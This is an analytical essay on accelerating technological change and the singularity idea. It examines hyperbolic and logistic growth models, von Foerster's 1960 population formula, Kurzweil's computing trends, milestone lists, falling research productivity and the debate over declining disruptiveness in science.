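# Is technological progress accelerating toward a point where machines outnumber and outpace people?

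## What does the claim say, and what would make it true?

Accelerating change is the idea that technology improves faster over time, because each generation of tools helps people build the next. Many writers who accept it expect the speed-up to lead to a technological singularity, a hypothetical time when technology, usually through artificial intelligence (AI), advances too fast for people to foresee or direct. The idea has circulated among mathematicians and computer scientists since the 1950s. Its popular version is roughly that people invent and consume ever more quickly, nothing slows them down, and at some point machines exceed people in number and ability.

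That version packs together four claims:

1. Progress is accelerating.
2. Nothing stops it before a tipping point, a threshold past which growth feeds itself and no longer depends on whatever started it.
3. Machines come to outnumber people.
4. Machines come to outpace people.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false, though people tend to accept or reject them together. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes a "linear takeover," in which human ability stays constant and machine ability rises by the same amount every year. If people score 100 on some scale, and machines start at 10 and gain 3 points a year, the machines catch up in year 30 and lead from then on, without progress ever speeding up. The change might still feel sudden, since people notice differences near the human level much more readily than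 differences far below it. Progress could also accelerate without producing any machine that matches a person. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought this would leave the world with "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed."

To test whether progress is accelerating, we have to choose something to measure, such as world output or computer speed, and track how long it takes to double. Doubling times that get shorter from one period to the next are evidence of acceleration, while steady or longer ones are evidence against it. This test is stricter than everyday usage. Many people would say that an economy growing by 3 percent every year is accelerating, because it adds more each year than the year before, but its doubling time stays the same.

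The claim that nothing will stop progress before a tipping point is harder to test because it is about the future. A long record of growth is weak support, for mathematical reasons explained below. Growth that continued as one technology after another was exhausted would be better support, as would signs that machines had begun to replace the people who produce the progress, such as research keeping its pace with fewer researchers. A growth rate that fell before the tipping point would count against the claim, as would a shortage of something growth needs, like energy or inventors. Vinge wrote that if the tipping point never came, computer hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it, and the world would end up with very powerful machines that nobody could improve further.

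To check whether machines outnumber people, someone first has to decide what counts as one machine, whether a robot, a phone, a chip, or a running copy of a program. The claim is then true if there are more of those units than people. If the answer changes with the unit, that is a reason not to read much into it.

For machines to outpace people, they would have to do a wide range of work, including invention, better, faster or more cheaply than skilled people. Beating people at a single task is weak evidence, since calculators have done that in arithmetic for decades. It would be evidence against the claim if machines repeatedly failed at ordinary work, or kept needing people to check and correct their results.

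### Two meanings of "saturation point"

People who discuss this claim often use "saturation point" for two nearly opposite events. Sometimes they mean that growth flattens, as sales of a new appliance do once almost every household owns one. At other times they mean that machines have come to outnumber and outpace people, which might happen if growth continued long enough.

"Saturation" here means the flattening of growth as a quantity nears its ceiling. A "crossover" is the moment when machines exceed people on a stated measure, such as number, traffic or output. The measure has to be stated because machines might pass people in number long before they pass them on any other measure, or the other way round.

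Crossover and saturation can both happen. Machine ability could level off well above human ability, after crossover, or below it, in which case crossover never happens. So to tell whether machines will overtake people, we need to know how high their ability will level off, not just that a curve is bending.

### Three ways to grow

Much of the argument turns on one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the quantity that grows, such as a population, the speed of computers, or the level of technology. dA/dt is how fast A is growing at a given moment. The constant k scales that rate, and the exponent r measures how strongly the existing amount of A helps to produce more.

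When r = 1, the speed of growth is proportional to the amount. The quantity then grows by a constant percentage per unit of time, and its doubling time stays the same, at about 0.69/k. This is exponential growth, familiar from compound interest. When r is greater than 1, the percentage rate itself rises as A rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. This is hyperbolic growth. It could arise if, for instance, better technology fed more people and more people meant more inventors. (With r below 1 the quantity still grows, but each doubling takes longer than the last.)

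A quantity that doubles every 10 years is 4 times its starting size after 20 years. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the last, the doublings take 10 years, 5 years, 2.5 years and so on. The sum 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … approaches 20 but never passes it, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. This is the case r = 2, and the solution is A = 20A₀/(20 − t), where A₀ is the starting amount and t is the number of years. The quantity is 20 times its starting size one year before the end and 7,300 times its starting size one day before the end, and the formula gives infinity at year 20.

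A date like that is called a finite-time singularity. In a short note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Hans Moravec (2003), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, solved the equation for exponents a little above 1 and found that they also produce a singularity, but at a later date. In general, the singularity comes after 1/((r − 1)g) years, where r is the exponent and g is the initial annual growth rate, written as a fraction. With the 5 percent initial growth rate from the example above, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.1 moves the singularity from year 20 to year 200, and lowering it to 1.01 moves it to year 2000. At exactly 1 there is no singularity. Whether the formula ever reaches infinity can therefore depend on a difference in r far too small to measure in historical data.

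Shrinking doubling times do not guarantee a singularity either. Suppose successive doublings take 10 years, then 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on. The sum of these times grows without limit, so the quantity stays finite at every date, even though it doubles more than 12,000 times in the first century. Mathematicians call this general pattern double exponential growth. Evidence that doubling times have been getting shorter therefore shows acceleration, but is not enough to show that anything becomes infinite at a particular date.

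The third curve has a ceiling built into it:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling. While A is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. As A approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. The result is a logistic curve, or S-curve, which stops getting steeper at its inflection point, where A is half of K. Sandberg gives a version for knowledge in which the number of useful facts is limited, so each new one gets harder to find as fewer remain.

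These three curves all start from 1. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 100 and the same k as the exponential.

| Year | Exponential, doubling every 10 years | Hyperbolic, each doubling in half the time | Logistic, ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 4.0 | infinite | 3.9 |
| 60 | 64 | no value | 39 |
| 100 | 1,024 | no value | 91 |

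At year 20 the exponential and logistic curves differ by about 3 percent, which is less than the error in most economic statistics. By year 100 the exponential is eleven times the logistic. A long record of growth is therefore weak evidence that growth will continue, because the early part of an S-shaped logistic curve fits the same record.

Sandberg finds few if any writers who think that progress could become infinite. He compares the singularities in growth models to those in theories of gravity, where they mark the limits within which the theory applies. A growth formula can fit the past well and still break down before the date when it predicts an infinite value. For example, a hyperbolic formula for world population that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published in 1960 stopped fitting after about 1970. Sandberg also complains, fairly, that some critics dismiss the whole idea of a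 technological singularity as unphysical because they assume it must involve a mathematical one. An AI system could surpass people at everything without any quantity becoming infinite.

### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" entered the subject through *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, his friend and one of the founders of computing, about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. He wrote that these seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race," beyond which human affairs could not go on as they had. His account is a single secondhand sentence that gives no mechanism or date and does not mention intelligent machines. Vinge later read it as a remark about ordinary progress, which seems right.

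The mechanism came from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), he imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion." He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

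Good's argument doesn't depend on any long historical speed-up. Technology could crawl along at a constant pace for centuries and the explosion would still follow once a machine crossed the threshold. It does depend on something he took for granted, namely that each improvement makes the next one easy enough to keep the process going. If better designs get harder to find faster than the designers get smarter, the explosion fizzles. (Whether AI systems that do AI research could really escape this is a large question of its own.)

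Vinge published the idea of the singularity in an opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, according to his own list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Ten years later, at a NASA-sponsored symposium, he presented the version that spread. It centered on intelligence greater than human, which might come from AI, computer networks, closer links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. He adopted Good's idea of a runaway and drew a conclusion about knowledge from it, that past this point "our models must be discarded." Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

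Moravec (1999) tried to turn this into equations in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He assumed that every unit added to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers by a fixed factor. If people do the research at a steady pace, knowledge grows linearly and computer speed grows exponentially, which is roughly what the chip industry had seen. Under the same assumption, if computers do the research at a rate proportional to their speed, their speed follows the hyperbolic law with r = 2. Sandberg reports that Moravec came to think his first assumption was far too optimistic, but also found singularities under several weaker ones. Sandberg also reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who discussed the models with Moravec and Vinge, found it hard to justify an exponent above 1 on theoretical grounds.

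That objection fits what Kurzweil, the best-known champion of the singularity, had already written. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, estimated that the rate of technical progress doubles about every decade and that this rate of acceleration is rising. His singularity is the nearly vertical stretch of the progress curve, where change looks infinitely fast to people as they are now, although the growth rates "remain finite." He also rejected the view that nobody can see past it, and described life after it at some length. Kurzweil (2006), in *Reinventing humanity*, later explicitly called the singularity a period of time.

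Writers have used the word "singularity" for rather different ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a research nonprofit he founded, sorted them into three schools: accelerating change (Kurzweil), the intelligence explosion (Good), and the "event horizon," past which the future is unpredictable (Vinge). He argued that the three ideas support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. Anyone who extends today's computing trend smoothly to 2099 assumes that the arrival of smarter-than-human minds won't change the trend, which contradicts Good's explosion. They also assume that people can work out what such minds will do, which contradicts the strong version of Vinge's view.

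Sandberg counts nine meanings of "singularity". One is the inflection point of a logistic curve, where change is fastest and then begins to slow. So two people can both say the singularity is near when one expects runaway growth and the other expects growth to level off.

These differences also determine which evidence is relevant. Long historical series are direct evidence about accelerating change because they can show whether growth has sped up. Sandberg doubts that they can support or refute an intelligence explosion or a limit to prediction, since neither has to arise from an existing trend. A century of growth data, whether flat or steep, would therefore not settle whether Good was right about an intelligence explosion.

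## Did human growth speed up for thousands of years, and why did that end?

The longest record of accelerating growth counts people, not machines. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, an article in the journal *Science*, gathered 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the curve that fitted them best. They arrived at this formula:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

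N is the number of people and t is the year, so the bracket is the number of years left until November 2026. Because the power 0.99 is so close to 1, the population is roughly 180 billion divided by the years left. This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent r of about 2.01, and the formula gives an infinite population when no years are left.

The fit gave the date a margin of 5.5 years on either side. The title's date, Friday 13 November 2026, was von Foerster's birthday, and Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) takes this as a sign that the exercise was partly tongue-in-cheek. The curve itself was serious work, and it typically missed the 24 estimates by about 7 percent. Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula and the population figures of his day to find the date to within 300 years,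 Elizabeth I to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30.

Here is the formula next to United Nations (UN) estimates of the real population, in billions:

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For about three decades, the formula underestimated the world's population. Demographers had disliked the article from the start. Harold Dorn wrote in *Science* in 1962 that its forecast would set a record for how quickly events proved it unreliable, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). Yet it was more accurate than the standard demographic projections of the 1960s and 1970s, which were repeatedly too low. As late as 1987, Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule." The population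 fell below the formula's prediction around 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), but Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has it still ahead in 1994. The two curves were so close in those years that small revisions to the population estimates can change the date.

Acceleration had ended well before that, though. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) lists the years in which the population reached each billion. Going from 1 to 2 billion took 123 years, from 1804 to 1927, and going from 2 to 4 billion took 47 years, to 1974. The next doubling, to 8 billion in 2022, took 48 years instead of the roughly 27 the formula predicted, so doubling times had stopped shrinking.

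The growth rate peaked at about 2.3 percent a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. Johansen and Sornette, working from older figures, put the peak at 2.1 percent in 1970. The slowdown took 30 years to show up in the total because the population had first risen above the formula's forecast. It grew by 2.1 percent a year between 1960 and 1974, when the formula implied 1.7 percent, and then by only 1.7 percent a year between 1974 and 1987, when the formula implied 2.2 percent. In 1987 the total still matched the forecast, even though growth had been slowing for two decades.

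Some critics saw at once why the formula had to fail eventually. A population can't double in less time than a pregnancy takes, about nine months, and the formula passes that limit in 2025. It passes a more realistic limit in about 2007, when it starts to predict growth of more than 5 percent a year. A birth rate of 50 per thousand people, near the highest that countries have recorded, would produce only 5 percent growth even if nobody died.

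### How more people could mean faster growth

Biologists usually expect crowding to slow a population's growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, follow a logistic curve, with their numbers levelling off as food runs short. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they can talk to each other. Animals that can't communicate compete for resources, while people form coalitions, and as the coalitions grow, humanity comes to resemble a single player in a game against nature. A larger population would then survive better, and its growth rate would rise with its size. They offered this as a hypothesis and didn't explain how a bigger coalition produces more food or fewer deaths.

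The economist Michael Kremer proposed a model in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and Johansen and Sornette set out a simple version of it. It starts from the observation that for nearly all of history, better technology led to more people rather than richer people. If a new plough raised the harvest, more children survived, and the population grew until everyone was back at subsistence. The level of technology therefore determines how many people the world can support.

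The model then assumes that everyone has the same small chance of coming up with a useful idea, and that new ideas build on old ones:

dA/dt = BLA

A is the stock of knowledge, L is the number of people, and B is a constant. Dividing both sides by A shows that knowledge grows at a percentage rate of BL, so twice as many people make it grow twice as fast. Since knowledge determines how many people can live, the population's percentage growth rate rises in step with knowledge's. The result is

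dL/dt = cL²

where c is another constant. This is the growth equation from the previous section with r = 2, very close to what von Foerster and colleagues had found by fitting a curve. Kremer got there from assumptions about food and ideas.

He tested the model on population estimates from archaeologists and anthropologists going back to 1 million BC. The growth rate did rise roughly in proportion to the population. He also compared regions that lost contact with each other when the seas rose at the end of the last ice age. If more people produce more ideas, the regions with the most people should have advanced fastest. That was roughly the case around 1500, when Europeans began crossing the oceans. The connected landmass of Africa and Eurasia had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then the small island of Tasmania.

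I find the comparison of landmasses more persuasive than the curve, because the regions differed in size before they differed in technology.

Still, the comparison covers only four regions, which also differed in crops, animals and climate. The assumption that the number of inventors rises in proportion to population is also doubtful. Much invention came in short bursts from fairly small places, such as ancient Greece, Renaissance Italy and eighteenth-century England. So the evidence supports a feedback between people and ideas, but it can't establish how strong that feedback was, and the date of any singularity depends on its strength.

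### A smooth acceleration or a few jumps?

Later fits to the same kind of data gave other dates. Johansen and Sornette used UN population figures for the years 0 to 1998. Their simplest curve reached infinity in 2078, with an exponent that works out to r = 1.5 instead of 2. When they added a wave whose cycles get shorter as the singularity approaches, the best fit moved to 2056. They repeated the fit with a few data points removed from either end and settled on 2052, give or take 10 years. One of their eight trials, which used only data up to 1970, gave a clearly different result from the rest.

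They knew that population growth was already slowing, and argued that this was compatible with a singularity. In nature, friction and limited size end the acceleration before anything reaches infinity, as when a coin spinning on a table wobbles faster and faster and then stops. On this view, the slowdown since about 1970 is a sign that humanity has begun a transition to some new regime. That may be right, but it makes the theory very hard to test, since both faster and slower growth count in its favor.

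In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, David Roodman (2020) fitted a model to world output instead of population, using a series that runs from 10,000 BC to 2019. He built random shocks into the growth equation so that the model would produce a spread of possible futures. The median date at which output became infinite was 2047. Roodman did not expect this to happen, but he took the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable and might someday shoot up or collapse. He also noted that growth in recent decades had been slower than his model would predict.

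In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson had instead described world output as three exponential eras: hunting, farming and industry. The doubling time stays about the same within each era, then drops sharply when the next begins. According to Johansen and Sornette, each of Hanson's eras grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. They also report that when he plotted the same data against the time left until 2050, he got a reasonably straight line with wiggles at the transitions. A hyperbolic curve would also give a straight line on that plot, so the data fit both descriptions.

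If growth follows a smooth hyperbola, it should speed up noticeably as the singularity gets closer. If growth happens in separate eras, it can stay steady for a long time and then jump without warning. Hanson thought the pattern of eras weakly suggested another jump within a century, to an economy that doubles in days, but that extrapolates from only two earlier jumps.

Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the ancient data are too poor to decide between these readings. Most figures for the distant past are rough guesses, and a smooth curve through them may reflect how the guesses were made. The record does clearly show one large acceleration around the Industrial Revolution, which either reading can explain.

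The population series supports his point. Johansen and Sornette mention that removing the first three points of their series moves its start from year 0 to 1500, so only three points cover the first fifteen centuries. They also note that population figures for past centuries all come from some kind of statistical model. Fitting a smooth curve to such figures therefore partly recovers the curve someone used to produce them.

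The 1960 formula also fits more recent estimates for the early centuries poorly. It gives about 95 million people for year 0, while Johansen and Sornette cite an estimate of 300 million. On their figures, the population then took more than 1,600 years to double, with periods of growth followed by periods of decline. That looks more like a long plateau than the early part of a hyperbola. In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, claims a good fit only for the period from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century. Growth certainly sped up over the past few centuries and was much faster than in the ancient world, but the evidence for a steady speed-up over thousands of years is much weaker.

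### Why extra output stopped becoming extra people

Kremer's feedback works only while a bigger harvest means a bigger population. That stopped being true during the demographic transition, the shift from many births and early deaths to few births and long lives. Deaths usually fell first, and Ediev attributes most of the rapid growth of recent centuries to falling mortality, especially among children. Once nearly all children survive, preventing deaths can add little more growth, and the population can keep accelerating only if women have more babies.

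Families had fewer children. IBTimes UK lists easier access to contraception, more education and paid work for women, and the move to cities among the causes. The average number of children per woman worldwide fell from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 today, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*. Output kept growing, but families used the gains to live better rather than to raise more children. In Kremer's terms, people were no longer at subsistence, so better technology no longer necessarily led to a larger population with more inventors.

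The timing varied between countries. RIKEN (2026), a Japanese research institute, reports that its researcher Itao compared birth rates with life expectancy and found two phases. In the first, common in Europe until around 1950, birth rates fell as lives grew longer, which kept population growth steady. After that, the relationship changed. Many developing countries also follow the second pattern, and some never went through the first. A formula fitted mostly to data from before 1950 was unlikely to capture this change.

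Von Foerster and colleagues had asked for something like it, a "peoplo-stat" that would work as a kind of thermostat for population. They calculated that holding numbers constant would mean cutting the birth rate by about half, and one method they mentioned was heavily taxing families with more than two children. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Ediev remarks that people seem to have had a peoplo-stat built in all along, since surveys almost everywhere find that they want about two children.

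The world's population is still growing, partly because large generations are now having children and partly because people live longer. The UN expects it to rise from 8.3 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then decline slightly by 2100. The population has already peaked in 63 countries and territories, including China, Japan and Russia. According to АПН's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* (2026), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that in 2026 world fertility probably fell below replacement level, the level at which each generation just replaces itself. If current trends continue, they expect the population to peak much sooner than the UN does, at about 9 billion by 2056. The disagreement is mostly about how far birth rates will fall, and neither forecast is consistent with a return to hyperbolic growth.

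In 2026, the economist Javier Birchenall revisited the 1960 *Science* article and found nothing wrong with its mathematics. He argued that its mistake was treating a temporary demographic pattern as a timeless law. Nautilus quotes his example of an observer in 200 BC who extrapolates the growth that followed the invention of farming and concludes that the population will reach today's size by the year 1000. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, makes a similar point about von Foerster in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026): "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right."

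Birchenall applies the same warning to people who now fear that humanity will die out. As a joke, he extended Japan's current rate of natural decrease, 0.77 percent a year, to the whole world and calculated that the planet would be empty on 5 May 3108. He also mentions forecasts about AI, and writes that today's rapid progress may be real and important without putting the world on an inevitable path to endless acceleration.

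His argument is a good reason to distrust the date, but it doesn't rule out the feedback. Ediev thinks the long fit may reflect a real process in which more people produced more knowledge, and more knowledge kept more people alive. If so, acceleration stopped because one part of this loop stopped working, and it could resume if something else replaced that part.

Johansen and Sornette describe a model in which this could happen with a constant population:

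dA/dt = bA^θK^β

K is capital, which includes machines, and b is a constant. The exponent θ measures how much existing knowledge helps to produce more, and β measures how much capital helps. Better technology raises output, part of which people save and invest in more capital. Because of this feedback, knowledge and capital reach infinity at a finite date if θ + β is greater than 1. For example, a θ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5 are enough because they add up to 1.1, though neither would be enough alone.

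The blogger Scott Alexander (2019) argued in *1960* that AI might turn money into researchers, much as extra food once turned into extra people. If machines did research, a growing economy could again produce more inventors, even with a shrinking human population. Alexander labeled the post "very speculative," according to the SSC Podcast (2019) version.

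## Is invention speeding up or slowing down today?

World population stopped accelerating around 1970, but computers kept improving, and people who think progress is still speeding up usually have computers in mind. Kurzweil used them as the main evidence for his law of accelerating returns. He took 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and calculated how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. This figure accelerated in the strict sense, because its doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by the time he wrote in 2001.

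The 49 machines span five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and eventually reaches a limit. Under his law, growth continues across the whole series because engineers switch to another technology when one nears its limit. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

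He gives two reasons why the chain should speed up. Better computers help engineers design the next ones, and success attracts more money. His model comes down to one equation:

dW/dt = cNW

In Kurzweil's model, computing power per dollar rises in proportion to the stock of knowledge about building computers. If spending on computing stays level, that knowledge grows exponentially, doubling at a fixed interval. If spending also grows exponentially, the doubling time keeps getting shorter. All of the acceleration in the model therefore comes from growth in spending.

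The curve Kurzweil fitted to the data implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900, 14 months in 2000 and ten and a half months in 2026. It's not clear that the speed-up continued after he wrote. The economist William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, found that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014, but thought the speed of individual chips might have improved more slowly in the last decade of that period. Running many chips in parallel and writing better software seemed to make up for it. The fastest supercomputers gained 82 percent a year between 2007 and 2016, doubling in speed every 14 months. That is total speed rather than speed per dollar, but the rate looks about the same as the one on Kurzweil's curve for 2000.

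Kurzweil's hardware forecasts have held up fairly well. He put the human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010. The fastest supercomputer in 2016 ran at more than four times that speed, though Nordhaus cites brain estimates of up to 10¹⁸. But no supercomputer in 2016 could do a person's job. Kurzweil wrote that hardware is necessary but not sufficient, and that software matters as much.

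### Do milestones really crowd toward the present?

Kurzweil's claim extends far beyond computing. He expects the twenty-first century to bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay from the University of Southern California, he has repeatedly predicted that by 2029 AI will be able to do everything a person can, and that the singularity will come by 2045. He supports the wider claim with milestones from evolution and history. Life's first steps took billions of years, and the first human tools took tens of thousands. By the year 1000, a major technological shift took a century or two, and by 2001, he thought, only a few years.

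Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, reproduce a well-known list of this kind, which researchers name after Kurzweil and the physicist Theodore Modis. It has 27 entries, from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Earlier researchers had measured the gap between each milestone and the next, and found that this formula fits the rate at which milestones arrive:

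rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

The gap before the next milestone is about half the time left until 2029. Alexander Panov's separate list of 20 events gives almost the same curve, ending in 2027.

Bellina and colleagues offer a mechanism for this. Inventions often combine older things, and the number of possible combinations grows explosively as those things accumulate. In a model of this kind that they fitted to the 27 milestones, each milestone makes the next one arrive about 1.67 times as fast. But the model reaches infinity at a finite date (a singularity) only if it treats the milestones as a continuous flow rather than as the separate events they are.

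A more basic problem is that the pattern may reflect who chose the events. On average, each entry in the list is a little less than half as old as the one before. This gives about three entries for every tenfold step back in time, such as from 100 to 1,000 years ago or from 1,000 to 10,000 years ago. A person who remembered recent history in more detail than distant history might produce the same list. If so, a sixth-century scholar would have produced a list with events packed more closely together near the sixth century.

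To answer the charge that he picked events to suit himself, Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists of events in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Most were by other people, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and they showed the same pattern. This rules out one man's bias, but the lists could still share a bias because their compilers all lived at about the same time. A better test would use lists written centuries ago.

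Recency can't explain the whole pattern, since life did remain single-celled for most of its history. But the choice of events is most open to argument in the last few centuries, which are the ones that matter for whether invention is speeding up now.

Even if we accept the list, the predicted date of the singularity depends heavily on where the list stops. Suppose a forecaster takes the last three gaps and assumes that later gaps will keep shrinking by the same factor. If the list stops at the fall of Rome, those gaps are about 6,100, 2,500 and 1,000 years, and the forecaster expects a singularity around 1250. Stopping at the Renaissance gives a date around 2850, stopping at the Industrial Revolution gives about 2200, and stopping at the physics of the early twentieth century gives a date before 2000. The dates in the list are also imprecise. It places the transistor and the discovery of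 DNA's structure in 1970, about two decades late, which is a large error for a curve that reaches infinity in 2029.

Bellina and colleagues also think such dates are unreliable. They write that Charlemagne would have predicted a singularity 300 years ahead, and Napoleon one 30 years ahead. This claim seems to misread von Foerster's margins of error, but their general point holds. For example, they mention a curve that was fitted to output per person and reached infinity in 2005.

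Modis, by contrast, fitted an S-curve to milestones like these and put the peak rate of change at around 1990. Researchers can therefore predict a coming explosion or conclude that a slowdown has already begun, depending on which curve they choose.

American patents are a less subjective record, since nobody has to judge which inventions were important. Bellina and colleagues find that the number of patents grew very rapidly until about 1860 and exponentially after that. The number of technology categories that patent examiners use grew only linearly until 1980. Measured by the number of patents, the percentage growth rate of invention has been roughly constant for more than a century.

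### More researchers for the same progress

A patent count also depends on how many people are trying to invent things. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tried to separate the two. They treat growth as a product:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. That number is estimated by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, so that rising salaries don't look like rising effort.

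Computer chips are the best-known case studied by Bloom and colleagues. The density of transistors kept doubling at about the same pace for decades, but by the end each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern of rising research effort and falling productivity in a range of other industries, products and firms. Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund extended the method beyond the United States in a follow-up cited by Nintil, a blog on science and technology. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review of this research from What's New Under the Sun, describes the rising effort across varied fields as striking.

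Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier draft that put the increase at 25 times, reasonably objects that this way of counting treats exponential growth as normal. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 33 million times as dense as it was at the start, and the next doubling adds 33 million times as much density as the first did. If that takes 18 or 25 times as many researchers, "harder" is an odd word for the change, because each researcher is adding more than a million times as much density as one did in the 1970s.

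Both calculations are correct, but the percentage version is the relevant one here because whether progress is accelerating depends on doubling times. It took 18 times the effort just to keep the doubling time from getting longer.

In the economy as a whole, even a growing research effort has not kept growth steady. Economists often measure technical progress by total factor productivity, the part of output growth that does not come from adding workers, machines and buildings. Nordhaus shows the American figures by decade from 1890 to 2014, using his own estimates and those of the economist Robert Gordon. Productivity growth rose from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and has been much slower since 1970. Between 2000 and 2014 it averaged 1.0 percent a year.

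Gordon's explanation in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) is that fundamental inventions have become rarer. Electricity, running water and the car changed almost every part of daily life, while computers mostly changed communication, entertainment and office work. This historical judgment is open to dispute, but the productivity figures are harder to dismiss. They cover the years when the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone spread, and show nothing that looks like sustained acceleration.

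Productivity statistics don't measure invention directly. A discovery raises productivity only after firms learn to use it, which can take decades. The statistics may also miss free services and improvements in quality, a problem Nordhaus tried to test for.

### The dispute over disruptive science

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. Their measure, the CD index, looks at what later authors cite:

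CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite a paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. A paper that makes earlier work obsolete should score near 1, because later authors cite it without its references, while one that builds on earlier work should score lower, down to a minimum of −1. If 6 later papers cite only the paper, 2 cite both and 12 cite only the references, the score is (6 − 2)/20, or 0.2.

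Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that the apparent decline came from a fall in the share of database entries without references. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, so the paper scores 1, the maximum, as soon as anyone cites it. A bug in the plotting software had left 972,161 of these top-scoring papers out of the original charts, although they remained in the analysis.

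The original statistical model explained 15 percent of the variation in paper scores. When the researchers added a single variable for missing references, it explained 95 percent, and the decline disappeared for papers and shrank for patents. The decline remained when they shuffled the citations at random. They also checked 100 papers and 100 patents that were recorded as having no references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have them. On this account, the measured decline mostly reflects improvements in how databases record references.

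Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the decline remains without these entries. When they removed the entries from their critics' own dataset, average disruptiveness still fell by about 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also criticized the dataset because about a fifth of it was not research. It included 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* books, which cite no sources. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had opened, 48 were also in the original study's database, which had recorded the references correctly for 45 of them.

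The reply seriously weakens the claim that database errors explain the whole decline, but it is less convincing about how much the remaining decline matters. With more than 22 million papers, almost any change will be statistically significant. Park and colleagues put the fall for papers at 0.082 and point out that this is close to the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). But the index runs from −1 to 1, so such a small gap also shows that the index barely separates Nobel-winning papers from average ones.

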